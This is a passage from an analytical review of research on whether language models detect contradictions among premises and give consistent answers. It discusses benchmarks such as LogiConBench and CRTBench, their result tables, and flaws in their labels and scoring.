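Open questions avoid the problem with labels. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt which says that John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than John, then asks who is taller. Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B all answered "John". This is only one question, and it asks for a name, but the models could have pointed out the contradiction.

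An answer with no objection doesn't prove that a model missed the conflict. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a math problem in which Maria uses both a quarter of a skein of yarn and 182 yards of it, amounts that don't agree. DeepSeek-R1 identified the conflict in its written reasoning and considered it repeatedly, but its final answer didn't clearly mention it.

### A prompt that offers "INCONSISTENT"

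Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, told models how to handle a conflict between statements. Their puzzles describe an invented map of 20 numbered objects. Each statement gives one object's position relative to the next, in units east or west and north or south, and the model must give the direction of one object from another.

For 20 objects, 19 such statements of relative position fix the whole map. The contradictory version has 20 statements, which cannot all be true. In a smaller example with three objects, if B is 5 units east of A and C is 3 units east of B, C is 8 units east of A and cannot also be 2 units west of A. The prompt included an instruction to output "INCONSISTENT" if the model detected contradictory information.

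The table shows how often nine models did so in 380 queries. It also shows their error rates on consistent maps described in the same way, first for east–west and then for north–south.

| Model | Reports the inconsistency | Errors on consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 72.7% / 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% | 81.3% / 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4% | 26.7% / 26.2% |
| o1-mini | 91.3% | 6.3% / 6.3% |
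| o4-mini | 98.9% | 0.0% / 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 76.2% / 76.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 31.1% | 79.8% / 72.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 21.8% | 73.6% / 83.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 41.3% | 55.1% / 57.3% |

OpenAI's two reasoning models, o1-mini and o4-mini, reported nearly every conflict, so a model from April 2025 can do the task well. GPT-4o missed 85% of the conflicts even though the prompt specified what to write. An unexplained label therefore can't be the whole reason that direct-answer models do badly on artificial premises.

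The second column suggests another reason. The models that found the fewest conflicts also made the most mistakes on consistent maps. A model has to add up 20 displacements correctly to see that they don't fit together, so these models may have trouble adding up the steps rather than recognizing that two results conflict.

Guessing between east and west would be wrong about half the time, so error rates above 70% suggest that some models read the directions backwards or that something went wrong in the scoring. Reading every direction backwards wouldn't hide a conflict, because inconsistent displacements remain inconsistent when all of them are reversed.

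Lin and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, meaning how often models answered "INCONSISTENT" when the map was consistent and the prompt offered that option. o4-mini solved consistent maps almost perfectly, so it probably raised few false alarms, but for R1-Distill-Qwen 7B there is no way to tell whether 41% reflects detection or a general tendency to give that answer. The 380 queries may also have little variety. Twenty objects form exactly 380 ordered pairs, so all of the queries may have come from a single contradictory map.

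### Circles that have a solution

False alarms can be very common in artificial puzzles. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) found this with statements about each other's truth. In one example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. The puzzle has exactly one solution, in which A and B are true and C is false, although it sounds like a paradox. A model has to try whole combinations to find the solution, because each statement depends on another and they can't be settled one at a time.

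Bae's prompt defined four answers: TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED and INCONSISTENT, which meant that no combination works. The test gave four open-weight models 144 circular systems, 36 for each answer. On average, the models answered "INCONSISTENT" for 64% of the inconsistent systems and 43% of the other 108. At those rates, about two in three of their "INCONSISTENT" answers were wrong.

To find out what caused the false alarms, Bae broke the circles in each system by replacing some references with the constants TRUE or FALSE, chosen to match a solution. Among systems with only one solution, which this change preserved, "INCONSISTENT" answers fell by 31 percentage points. The models evidently treated circularity itself as a sign of contradiction. This gives the right answer for "This sentence is false" but causes a false alarm whenever a circular system has a solution.

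Bae also restated the same systems as plain logical constraints, with no statements about truth. For systems with one solution, false alarms fell by 36 points compared with the circular wording. But correct detection of the inconsistent systems also fell, from 64% to 16%, so much of the models' apparent skill at finding inconsistencies depended on the circular wording. A test without solvable circular systems would have credited the models with that skill.

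### Logic inertia and its proposed cure

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) uses the term "logic inertia" for a model's tendency to keep deducing after its premises have become inconsistent. In the paper's basic example, Anne is green or blue. Anyone green or blue is cold, anyone cold is rough, anyone rough is young, and anyone young is cold and nice, so Anne is cold, rough, young and nice. The contradictory version adds that she is "not cold or not nice".

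Three small models, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, scored 100% on the basic puzzles and 0% on the contradictory ones. Much of this drop comes from the scoring. The right answer to every question about a contradictory puzzle is "False" by the study's convention, and a puzzle counts as correct only if the model answers all of its questions that way. A model that keeps even one "True" from the basic version gets no credit for that puzzle.

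The convention also rewards a model that answers "False" for other reasons, so a model's score is weak evidence of whether it detects contradictions. On 800 questions about contradictory puzzles, GPT-4o got 56.0% right and Gemma 3 4B got 43.9%, while random guessing would get 50%. A model that ignored the contradiction might do even better, because in a sample of 42 such questions that Bao and colleagues translated for a proof checker, 30 already had the answer "False" before the convention applied.

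In its written reasoning, GPT-4o often noted that A, "A implies B" and "not B" were inconsistent, and then concluded B anyway. DeepSeek-R1 similarly noted the conflict in the yarn example and carried on.

Bao and colleagues propose a training method with four stages:

1. The model learns from worked solutions that begin by checking the facts.
2. It learns to prefer solutions that stop at a contradiction over solutions that continue.
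3. It learns to treat logically equivalent rules alike.
4. It writes its own solutions, and a program that applies the rules mechanically rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones.

The third stage was needed because the first two taught the model to rely on wording. Accuracy fell from 100% to 32.7% when the researchers rewrote rules using De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both P and Q" into "not P or not Q". The third stage adds a penalty for treating the two versions differently:

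penalty = (1/2T) Σₜ [KLₜ(x ‖ x′) + KLₜ(x′ ‖ x)]

Here x is the original puzzle, x′ is the reworded one, and T is the length of the model solution in tokens (words or pieces of words). KLₜ measures how much the model's predictions for token t differ between the two puzzles, and is zero if the predictions are identical.

The table shows the results for the smaller of two models, Qwen2 1.5B.

| Training | Basic puzzles | Contradictory puzzles | Puzzles with several rewordings |
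|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 81.2% | 34.4% | 99.3% |
| All four stages | 100% | 100% | 77.3% |

Learning to ignore changes of wording made the model miss changes that mattered, so accuracy on contradictions fell by two thirds. The fourth stage restored it but somewhat lowered accuracy on reworded puzzles. The larger model, Qwen3 8B, ended with 100% in all three columns.

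The fix works on these puzzles, but the puzzles all come from one template. The researchers made 100 groups of them, trained on 80 and tested on the other 20. As in the tax study, only the contradictory versions contain an added sentence, so a model could score 100% by learning to recognize that sentence.

Tests on other material are a partial answer. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained in all four stages recognized 98.2% of contradictions in LogicNLI, a collection of logic problems, and 89.4% of those in MultiNLI. With ordinary training, it recognized 58.5% and 34.1%, respectively. But these tests contained only contradictions, so a model that called everything a contradiction would have scored 100%. The paper also gives conflicting scores on contradictory puzzles for what appears to be the same comparison model, 97.2% in one table and 0% in another.

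### What training to reason changes

Reasoning models did better than direct-answer models on both the chains and the maps, but many of the comparisons are between unrelated models, and comparisons between more closely related models are more informative. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, and also trained smaller Llama and Qwen models on R1's written reasoning. On the contradictory maps, R1 beat V3 by 20 percentage points, R1-Distill-Llama 8B beat Llama 3 8B by 22, and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B beat Qwen2 7B by 19. The smaller pairs are not exact matches, because DeepSeek started from later versions of Llama and Qwen than the ones compared here.

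In the chain puzzles, R1-Distill-Llama 8B scored 72.5% on contradictions, and its relative Llama 3.1 8B scored 0%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of training, because Islam and colleagues limited direct-answer models to 128 tokens and asked for one word, whereas most reasoning models had about 8,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B therefore had little room to work through the chain in writing. The map prompts called for a step-by-step analysis from every model, so room to write is less likely to explain the differences there.

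Reasoning does not help every model either. Gemma 4 12B scored 0% when answering directly and 7.5% when reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

Longer reasoning may also reduce false alarms. Qwen3-VL 8B, which wrote at length in Bae's test, labeled about 12% of the circles with one solution as inconsistent, compared with 52% to 61% for the other three models. Since only one model wrote at length, the difference could easily be due to something else about Qwen.

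These gains seem to conflict with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning models abstain less often than the models they were built from. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) similarly found that most reasoning models flag early on that a question may lack necessary information, but seldom act on it. One possible explanation is that a contradiction in a chain interrupts the reasoning. A model that writes out each step will derive X2 and then reach a premise that X2 is false, whereas a missing fact never produces such a clash. The tax cases of Sadowski and Chudziak fit this explanation less well, since reasoning models usually returned an amount anyway, but in those cases a model can simply use one side of the conflict.

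Better detection on the maps could come from better arithmetic, noticing more conflicts, or reporting them more readily. For R1 and V3, arithmetic is a plausible explanation, because R1 made far fewer mistakes on consistent maps. Arithmetic doesn't explain the difference between the Llama models, because R1-Distill-Llama 8B was about as bad at consistent maps as Llama 3 8B but reported three times as many conflicts. Either it noticed more of them or it used the label "INCONSISTENT" more freely. Running both models on consistent maps with the same label available would help show which.

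## From pairs to sets of statements

The chains and maps built from invented rules contained conflicts that no two statements produce on their own. The simplest such conflict involves three statements: "Ann is taller than Bea", "Bea is taller than Cy" and "Cy is taller than Ann". They cannot all be true, because the first two make Ann taller than Cy. But any two can be true together, so a system that compared them two at a time would find no conflict.

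The same thing happens with ordinary logical words. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an example with three statements: a train arrives at either 8 or 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9.

Checking somewhat larger groups of statements doesn't solve the problem. A proof in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* amounts to the following example. Suppose four guests are staying in a hotel with three rooms, and for each pair of guests, there is a statement that the two have different rooms. These six statements cannot all be true, but any five of them can, because the two guests in the omitted statement can share a room. Finding the conflict therefore requires checking all six together. With more guests and rooms, the smallest conflicting set can be made as large as one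 likes.

### What pairwise checking costs

A set of n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three statements, 10 for five, 435 for 30 and 4,950 for 100. Checking every subset instead of every pair is impractical, because 30 statements have more than a billion subsets.

Pairwise checking also raises more false alarms as sets grow. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, and a system calls a set inconsistent if the judge flags any pair in it. If the errors are independent, the system will wrongly flag about 10% of consistent sets of five statements and 99% of consistent sets of 30.

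Song and colleagues measured the difference on two collections of small sets. In Set-LConVQA, which consists of question-answer pairs, every inconsistent set contains two answers that directly contradict each other, such as that a desk is brown and that it is pink. In Set-SNLI, which they built from SNLI sentences, some conflicts appear only when one reads the whole set. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent sets.

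| System | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.584 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.919 | 0.713 |
| o3-mini, pair by pair | 0.780 | 0.588 |
| o3-mini, whole set | 0.964 | 0.918 |
| Set-consistency network, whole set | 0.969 | 0.941 |

Both OpenAI models scored much higher when given the whole set at once than when comparing pairs, even on Set-LConVQA, where comparing pairs could in principle catch every conflict. False alarms from the pairwise comparisons are a likely reason, though macro-F1 doesn't separate them from missed conflicts.

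The network in the last row is a small language model that Song and colleagues trained to give each set a single number, which they call its energy. Consistent sets should get low numbers and inconsistent sets high ones. Training compares a consistent set C with an inconsistent set I and applies the penalty

max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α)

where E is the energy and α is a margin. With a margin of 1, energies of 0.2 for C and 0.9 for I give a penalty of 0.3. If I's energy rises above 1.2, the penalty disappears. Training also merges sets and teaches the network that, for example, two inconsistent sets together should score higher than one. At the end, a cut-off turns the number into a verdict.

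The network takes little compute to run, but it has learned to judge consistency only in the two collections it was trained on. The scores in the table are for a version trained on both. A version trained only on Set-LConVQA scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI, and one trained only on Set-SNLI scored 0.508 on Set-LConVQA, which is about what guessing would give.

### One known situation and all possible ones

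Logic offers a precise way to compare consistency detection with factual question answering. Basic sentences, such as "the lamp is on" and "the window is open", can be combined into compound statements with "and", "or" and "not". Someone who knows which basic sentences are true can easily work out whether a compound statement is true by filling in those values. The work grows only with the length of the statement.

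A set of statements is consistent if at least one way of assigning true or false to its basic sentences makes every statement true. With m basic sentences there are 2ᵐ possible assignments, or about a million when m is 20. Deciding whether any of them works is the propositional satisfiability problem. A proposed assignment is easy to check, but no known method for finding one is fast in every case. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also give fast methods for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

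Knowing all the facts means knowing just one of those 2ᵐ situations, which settles the question only if every statement is true there.

The NP-completeness result concerns the hardest cases as the number of basic sentences grows, and a short news report is not one of those cases. The result therefore does not show that NP-completeness is why models fail at checking consistency. But even a small set of statements can require a systematic search, which a question about a single fact does not.

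### How LogiConBench makes its labels

*LogiConBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this search. A program generates all of its roughly 280,000 samples, each containing two to five statements. The detailed figures come from the version submitted to the ICLR conference, and the abstract of the published paper repeats that version's main result.

The program starts with a basic sentence p and builds a graph of statements linked to it. "p and q" implies p, p implies "p or q", and p excludes "not p". The program can add further statements to each new one in the same way. To make a sample, it picks a few statements from the graph, finds a short path that connects them, and works out which combinations of true and false the links on that path allow. Templates then turn the symbols into sentences with randomly chosen words, so the facts a model has stored help it little.

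An example adapted from the paper's appendix has three statements:

- A: The lamp is on or the window is shut.
- B: The lamp is on.
- C: The lamp is off and the door is open.

B implies A, and C excludes B. If B is true, A must be true and C false. If B is false, the door and the window can be in any state, so A and C can each be true or false. That leaves five consistent combinations out of eight, written here in the order A, B, C with T for true and F for false: TTF, TFT, TFF, FFT and FFF. The appendix prints FTF instead of TFF, which is an error because B cannot be true while A is false.

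*LogiConBench* uses such samples in three tasks. In the discriminative task, the model sees the statements with one combination of truth values, such as TFT, and judges whether that combination is consistent. In the enumerative task, it lists all the consistent combinations. In the generative task, it writes new statements that should be consistent with one another.

The labels are less exact than the paper implies. Suppose C were "The lamp is off and the window is shut". The path from A to C still runs through the lamp, so the program would still allow five combinations. But C now implies A, and A implies that B or C is true. Together these rule out FFT and TFF, leaving three combinations. The program misses this because the window is not on the path.

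Such errors can only make an inconsistent combination look consistent, because every link on the path is a real logical relation, so any combination the path rules out is inconsistent. These errors could be common, since the program draws the basic sentences from a list of only eight and long statements will often share some.

Eight basic sentences have only 256 possible combinations of true and false, so a program could check every label against all of them. *JustLogic* (2025), another test of deduction, includes such a check, and the stated label was right for 6,972 of its 7,000 items. The submitted version of *LogiConBench* reports no such check.

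### What 14 models scored

The table shows the share of items that each model judged correctly in the discriminative task with no examples in the prompt. Half of the items were inconsistent.

| Model | Two statements: consistent | Two: inconsistent | Two: overall | Five statements: consistent | Five: inconsistent | Five: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4-fast | 95% | 93% | 94% | 75% | 97% | 86% |
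| gpt-5 | 88% | 92% | 90% | 78% | 97% | 88% |
| deepseek-r1-0528 | 85% | 95% | 90% | 64% | 95% | 80% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 62% | 86% | 74% | 34% | 94% | 64% |
| qwen3-235b | 49% | 88% | 68% | 54% | 59% | 57% |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 58% | 59% | 59% | 48% | 67% | 57% |
| llama-3.1-405b | 64% | 44% | 54% | 65% | 37% | 51% |
| qwen2.5-7b | 18% | 92% | 55% | 44% | 43% | 43% |
| phi-4-reasoning-plus | 11% | 95% | 53% | 25% | 65% | 45% |
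| mixtral-8x7b | 65% | 39% | 52% | 79% | 14% | 47% |
| o3-mini | 58% | 42% | 50% | 64% | 16% | 40% |
| claude-3.5-haiku | 41% | 45% | 43% | 95% | 2% | 49% |
| llama-3.1-8b | 36% | 32% | 34% | 57% | 7% | 32% |
| gpt-4o | 37% | 29% | 33% | 47% | 15% | 31% |

Chen and colleagues found that in 2025 the most advanced models, such as gpt-5 and grok-4-fast, scored above 95% on earlier consistency benchmarks, including Song and colleagues' collections, so those benchmarks no longer distinguish between strong models.

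As the number of statements grows, the top models become less accurate only on the consistent items. At five statements, gpt-5 gets 97% of the inconsistent items right and 78% of the consistent ones. It may be reporting conflicts that don't exist. But the same pattern would appear if some inconsistent items were mislabeled as consistent, which is more likely in larger sets because the path can miss more relations.

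Some of the paper's other numbers are unusable. A table for harder items, where changing one label in the combination would reverse the verdict, contains accuracies of up to 109%. The table also has patterns that real measurements would not produce. For every model, accuracy is 0.9 times the overall figure on consistent items and 1.1 times on inconsistent items, and each extra statement raises the overall figure by exactly 0.05 points.

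### Scores below chance

Random guessing would score about 50%, but gpt-4o scored 33% with two statements. On 1,000 items, that is far too low to be due to chance.

A preference for one answer cannot explain it either. If a model ignores the statements and answers "consistent" 70% of the time, it will get 70% of the consistent items right and 30% of the inconsistent ones. The two figures add up to 100% whatever the model's preference, but for gpt-4o they add up to only 66%.

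One possibility is that about a third of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no", and so were marked wrong regardless of the item. The paper's scoring appendix gives a format rate for the enumerative task but not for this one. The reward scheme in a training experiment on the same task includes a third answer, "unknown", and a model that gave this answer in the main test would lose credit on both halves.

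Alternatively, gpt-4o may have misinterpreted the question. According to the appendix, "yes" is the correct answer when a combination is consistent. Elsewhere, the paper describes the task as deciding whether the combination leads to a contradiction, in which case "yes" would mean it is inconsistent. If a model interpreted the prompt the second way, better reasoning would lower its score.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores on two statements to 58% for gpt-4o, from 59% to 85% for gemini-2.5-pro, and from 50% to 76% for o3-mini. Three examples can hardly teach a model logic, but they show it what kind of answer to give. o3-mini also scored above 0.9 on both of Song and colleagues' collections, so inability is a poor explanation for its results here. Inability better explains the results of llama-3.1-8b, which reached only 37% with examples, though that model also used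 the required format in under half of its replies on the enumerative task.

The result for claude-3.5-haiku at five statements is different. It judged 95.1% of the consistent items correctly but only 2.4% of the inconsistent ones. The two figures add up to almost 100%, as one would expect from a model that calls nearly all sets of statements consistent regardless of their content. Examples barely changed the figures, which were 94.2% and 3.1% with them.

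With two statements, however, the same model got 41% and 45% right and did not lean toward "consistent". The lean appeared at three statements and grew as the number of statements increased. Perhaps the model falls back on that answer when a problem gets too hard. Its overall score of 49% obscures the fact that it detected almost no inconsistencies.

### Listing every consistent combination

The enumerative task is much harder. An answer counts as exact only if it contains every consistent combination and no others, and five statements have 32 possible combinations. With three worked examples in the prompt, gpt-5 gave exact answers for 41%, 51%, 30% and 16% of samples with two, three, four and five statements respectively, an average of 34%. Without examples, it averaged 29%. No other model averaged more than about 12%.

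Part of the drop from the discriminative task occurs because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. But with the same kind of prompt, gpt-5 judged 93% of single combinations correctly for two statements. At that rate, four judgments should all be right about 75% of the time, yet only 41% of its complete lists were correct. So making a complete list adds some difficulty beyond judging each combination.

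The errors were mostly omissions. Given five statements and no examples, gpt-5 listed only 57% of the combinations in the answer key, but 91% of those it listed were in the key. It may have stopped searching too soon, or the key may wrongly include inconsistent combinations. Checking the key with truth tables would show how much each explanation contributes.

Training helps small models more than the paper suggests. Llama-3.1-8b gave almost no exact answers, but a related 8-billion-parameter model averaged 18% after training on 1,000 solved samples. That is well below gpt-5's score but higher than every other model's in the comparison.

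*LogiConBench* tests whether stored facts interfere by replacing the random basic sentences with common-sense or counterfactual ones while keeping the logic the same. The paper concludes that this makes little difference. That is true for gpt-5, whose F1 was between 0.64 and 0.78 with both kinds of sentence, but the paper's tables show lower average F1 scores on counterfactual sentences for all 13 other models. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.62 to 0.11 and grok-4-fast's from 0.74 to 0.41. Exact accuracy changed less, partly because it was already low for most models. Given the errors elsewhere in the paper, these drops need to be replicated before anyone relies on them, but they don't support the claim that wording hardly matters.

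The generative task tests consistency less than its name suggests. The model gets two to five groups of basic sentences with their truth values and writes ten statements for each group. A combination of one statement per group passes only if all of them are true under the given values, so statements that agree with each other but not with those values fail. The pass rate for grok-4-fast fell from 84% with two groups to 43% with five. Much of that fall would happen even if the share of true statements stayed the same as groups were added. If 90% of a model's statements were true, 81% of the combinations of two would pass and 59% of the combinations of five.

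### Finding the smallest conflict

Someone who has to correct 30 inconsistent statements needs to know which ones conflict, not only that the set is inconsistent. They need a minimal conflicting subset, which is an inconsistent subset that becomes consistent if any one statement is removed. The three statements about Ann, Bea and Cy form such a subset. Removing at least one statement from every minimal conflicting subset makes the whole set consistent.

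*Global Consistency Repair* finds these groups with QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004, and uses a language model to judge whether a group is consistent. The algorithm leaves out a batch of statements and checks whether the rest still conflict. If they do, it discards the batch. If they don't, the batch contains at least one statement the conflict depends on, so the algorithm splits the batch and tests the smaller parts.

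Suppose the three statements about height are numbers 2, 3 and 7 in a list of eight:

1. The judge finds the whole list inconsistent.
2. Statements 5 to 8 alone are consistent, so the conflict needs something from 1 to 4.
3. The algorithm narrows down 1 to 4 while keeping 5 to 8 in the list. It drops 1 and 4, and keeps 2 and 3.
4. It then turns to 5 to 8, keeping 2 and 3. Without 5 and 6 there is still a conflict, so one call removes them both.
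5. Without 7 the conflict disappears, so 7 stays. Without 8 it remains, so 8 goes.

The number of calls grows roughly as k log n, where k is the size of the conflict and n is the number of statements. No method that relies on yes-or-no answers can do much better. Thirty statements contain 435 pairs, so identifying one conflicting pair takes at least nine yes-or-no answers in the worst case. Checking every pair takes 435 calls and would still miss the conflict among the three statements about height.

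These guarantees assume that the judge is always right, but no language model is. One wrong answer can make the algorithm discard a statement that is part of the conflict, or delete a harmless one. The judge rechecks the whole remaining set after each repair, so it may catch a conflict it missed earlier, but the algorithm never restores a statement it wrongly deleted.

The method worked well on sets of about 28 claims with two to six planted contradictions. Seven models kept between 57% and 93% of the claims they should have kept when they picked out the largest consistent subset in one go, and 96% or more when they used the step-by-step search. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with logic, because picking in one go meant copying out every retained claim in full, whereas the search needs only one-word verdicts. On a second collection, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower with the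 search (F1 of 0.964) than in one go (0.989).

Every planted contradiction in the first collection was between just two claims. The results show that a model can find a contradictory pair among many statements that don't conflict, using few calls, but they don't show whether it would find a conflict like the one between Ann, Bea and Cy.

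## Reworded questions and agreement among a model's own answers

A model may also give conflicting answers when someone asks it several related questions one at a time. Tests for such conflicts measure answer consistency rather than consistency detection. The simplest tests use several wordings of the same question.

### One question in five versions

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a collection of 350 question "families", each with a base question and four logical rewordings. In the family below, every version also includes the statement that it is raining.

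| Version | Rule | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, the ground is wet. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same as base | Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | Same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive voice | Same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

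The contrapositive of "if P, then Q" is "if not Q, then not P", which is logically equivalent. The passive version is a control that changes the grammar but not the logic. Some families, such as those about "all" and "some", replace one of these four rewordings with another.

Models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct. This is stricter than answer consistency, because a model's answers could all be wrong and still agree with each other. The table shows the results from April 2026.

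| Model | Base question correct | All five correct | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
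| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini answers nearly every base question correctly but answers all five versions correctly in only 60.3% of families, compared with 96.9% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. GPT-5.4-mini makes almost no errors on the passive-voice versions, and most of its errors are on the contrapositive and double-negation versions.

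Gu and Chen define the last four columns as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the rewording right. That can't be correct for every row, because all 350 families include a double negation and a negation flip, yet four models score higher in one of those two columns than on the base questions alone. The columns probably show how often the two answers agreed, whether or not they were right. The difference between the two definitions is negligible for GPT-5.4-mini, because it got so few base questions wrong.

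Some base questions, such as whether cats are mammals, only require a stored fact, and the difficulty is in keeping track of the negations added to the question. GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning answered all five versions correctly in only half of the families built on stacked negations.

### When more reasoning produces more wrong abstentions

Reasoning models did better than direct-answer models on most of the invented premises described earlier, and reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini here too. GPT-5.4's overall score stayed at 86.6% with reasoning because a gain on stacked negations, from 50% to 94%, was offset by losses elsewhere, including a fall from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some".

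Nearly all of that fall came from GPT-5.4 answering "Cannot be determined" more often on the 250 questions about "all" and "some". It gave this answer 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it, and Gu and Chen marked it wrong every time. Outside this category, reasoning raised the share of families with five correct answers from 85.7% to 97.7%.

Gu and Chen see this as excessive caution, but the model may instead have applied a different convention. In traditional logic, "All the guests are vegetarian" implies that some guest is vegetarian, but in modern logic it doesn't, because there might be no guests. If the answer key follows the traditional rule, a model could reason carefully and still disagree with it. The researchers checked every family themselves but did not measure how often independent people agreed with their answers, so the 119 questions are worth checking.

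### How much of the gap is ordinary error

Gu and Chen call the difference between 98.9% and 60.3% an "accuracy-consistency gap". The two figures are hard to compare, though, because the 98.9% figure requires one correct answer to the easiest version, while the 60.3% figure requires five correct answers, some to harder versions.

Multiplying GPT-5.4-mini's rates on the four main rewordings shows how much this matters:

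0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

This is the share of families that would have no errors on any of the four rewordings if errors on each were independent. Accounting for the families that use other rewordings raises the estimate to about 60%, almost exactly the observed score. The model's accuracy across all 1,750 questions, roughly 90%, gives a similar estimate, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

A model that answers the base question correctly and its double negation incorrectly still contradicts itself, which matters to anyone relying on its answers. But the family score adds little to the separate rates, which already show that GPT-5.4-mini makes more mistakes on some wordings than on others.

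The contrapositive version of the rain question means the same as the base version but is harder because it requires a longer deduction. In the base version, the rule leads straight from rain to wet ground. In the contrapositive version, a model has to suppose that the ground is dry, infer that it is not raining, find that this conflicts with the stated fact, and conclude that the ground is wet. The negation flip is harder because, in everyday English, "No" in reply to "Is the ground not wet?" can mean either that the ground is wet or that it isn't.

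Showing a separate consistency problem requires versions of a question that are about equally hard. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on ordinary paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, with no added negations. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five percentage points, but for some models the result changed on more than 20% of individual questions. Some of these changes are less serious than the figure suggests, because on the factual questions a switch from a wrong answer to no answer also counted.

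Random variation could also produce such changes, since a model may answer the same question differently on another run. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having four models answer seven wordings of each question five times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right.

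This is better evidence than the CRTBench gap that wording itself changes what a model gets right, although some paraphrases may still be slightly harder than others. A similar control for CRTBench would compare the rewordings with unrelated questions that contain the same negations and need the same number of steps. To test detection as well, researchers could show a model its two conflicting answers and ask whether both can be right.

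### Several questions about the same facts

People often ask several questions about the same situation, but they seldom ask one question five ways. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 "case files" of facts and rules, such as rules for booking meeting rooms. A model had to decide whether each case file proved, ruled out, or left unknown each of about five statements. Software then translated the answers into logic and checked whether they could all be true together with the case file.

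DeepSeek-R1 judged 80% of the statements correctly, but only 56% of its sets of answers passed this check. Four other models passed between 46% and 55% of the time. Unlike the CRTBench score, this one measures whether a model's answers are compatible with each other, not whether they are correct. A model could pass every time by answering "unknown" to everything, because those answers make no claims that could conflict.

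Many of these failures may not be contradictions between answers, although the title suggests they are. The check includes the case file, so a single answer that contradicts the stated facts fails the whole set. For answers to conflict only with each other, the model must commit itself on questions that the facts leave open. If exactly one of Ann and Bea has the key, "Ann has it" and "Bea has it" each fit the facts, but a model that accepts both has contradicted itself. The reported scores do not separate these two kinds of failure.

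Salla and colleagues also tried a repair step, in which the software identifies a group of conflicting answers and the model revises one or more of them. This raised DeepSeek-R1's pass rate from 56% to 94% and its accuracy from 80% to 85%.

They report that the gains did not come from answering "unknown" more often. This is difficult to reconcile with the results of a simpler version of the method, which replaces a conflicting answer with "unknown". In one comparison, that version raised the pass rate from 62% to 92%, while the share of "unknown" answers rose from 18% to 19%. Changing even one answer to "unknown" in each set that newly passed should have raised that share by about six points, unless other answers changed from "unknown" to something else.

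### Models that judge their own output

A model's work can also conflict with its own answers about that work. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4o correctly explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme, writing lines that don't follow it, and then recognizing that they don't rhyme.

Exams rely on the idea that a person who answers certain questions correctly must understand the concept being tested. Mancoridis and colleagues call such questions a "keystone". They use the term "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages, for when a model answers the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept.

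In one study, seven models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required them to produce an example and 40% of those that required them to edit one.

For judging whether something was an example of the concept, the paper reports a potemkin rate of 0.55, which corresponds to an error rate of about 27.5%. The researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling seems to inflate the figures and makes the tables confusing. The scale is legitimate, but readers who mistake the potemkin rate for a percentage of errors will overestimate the problem.

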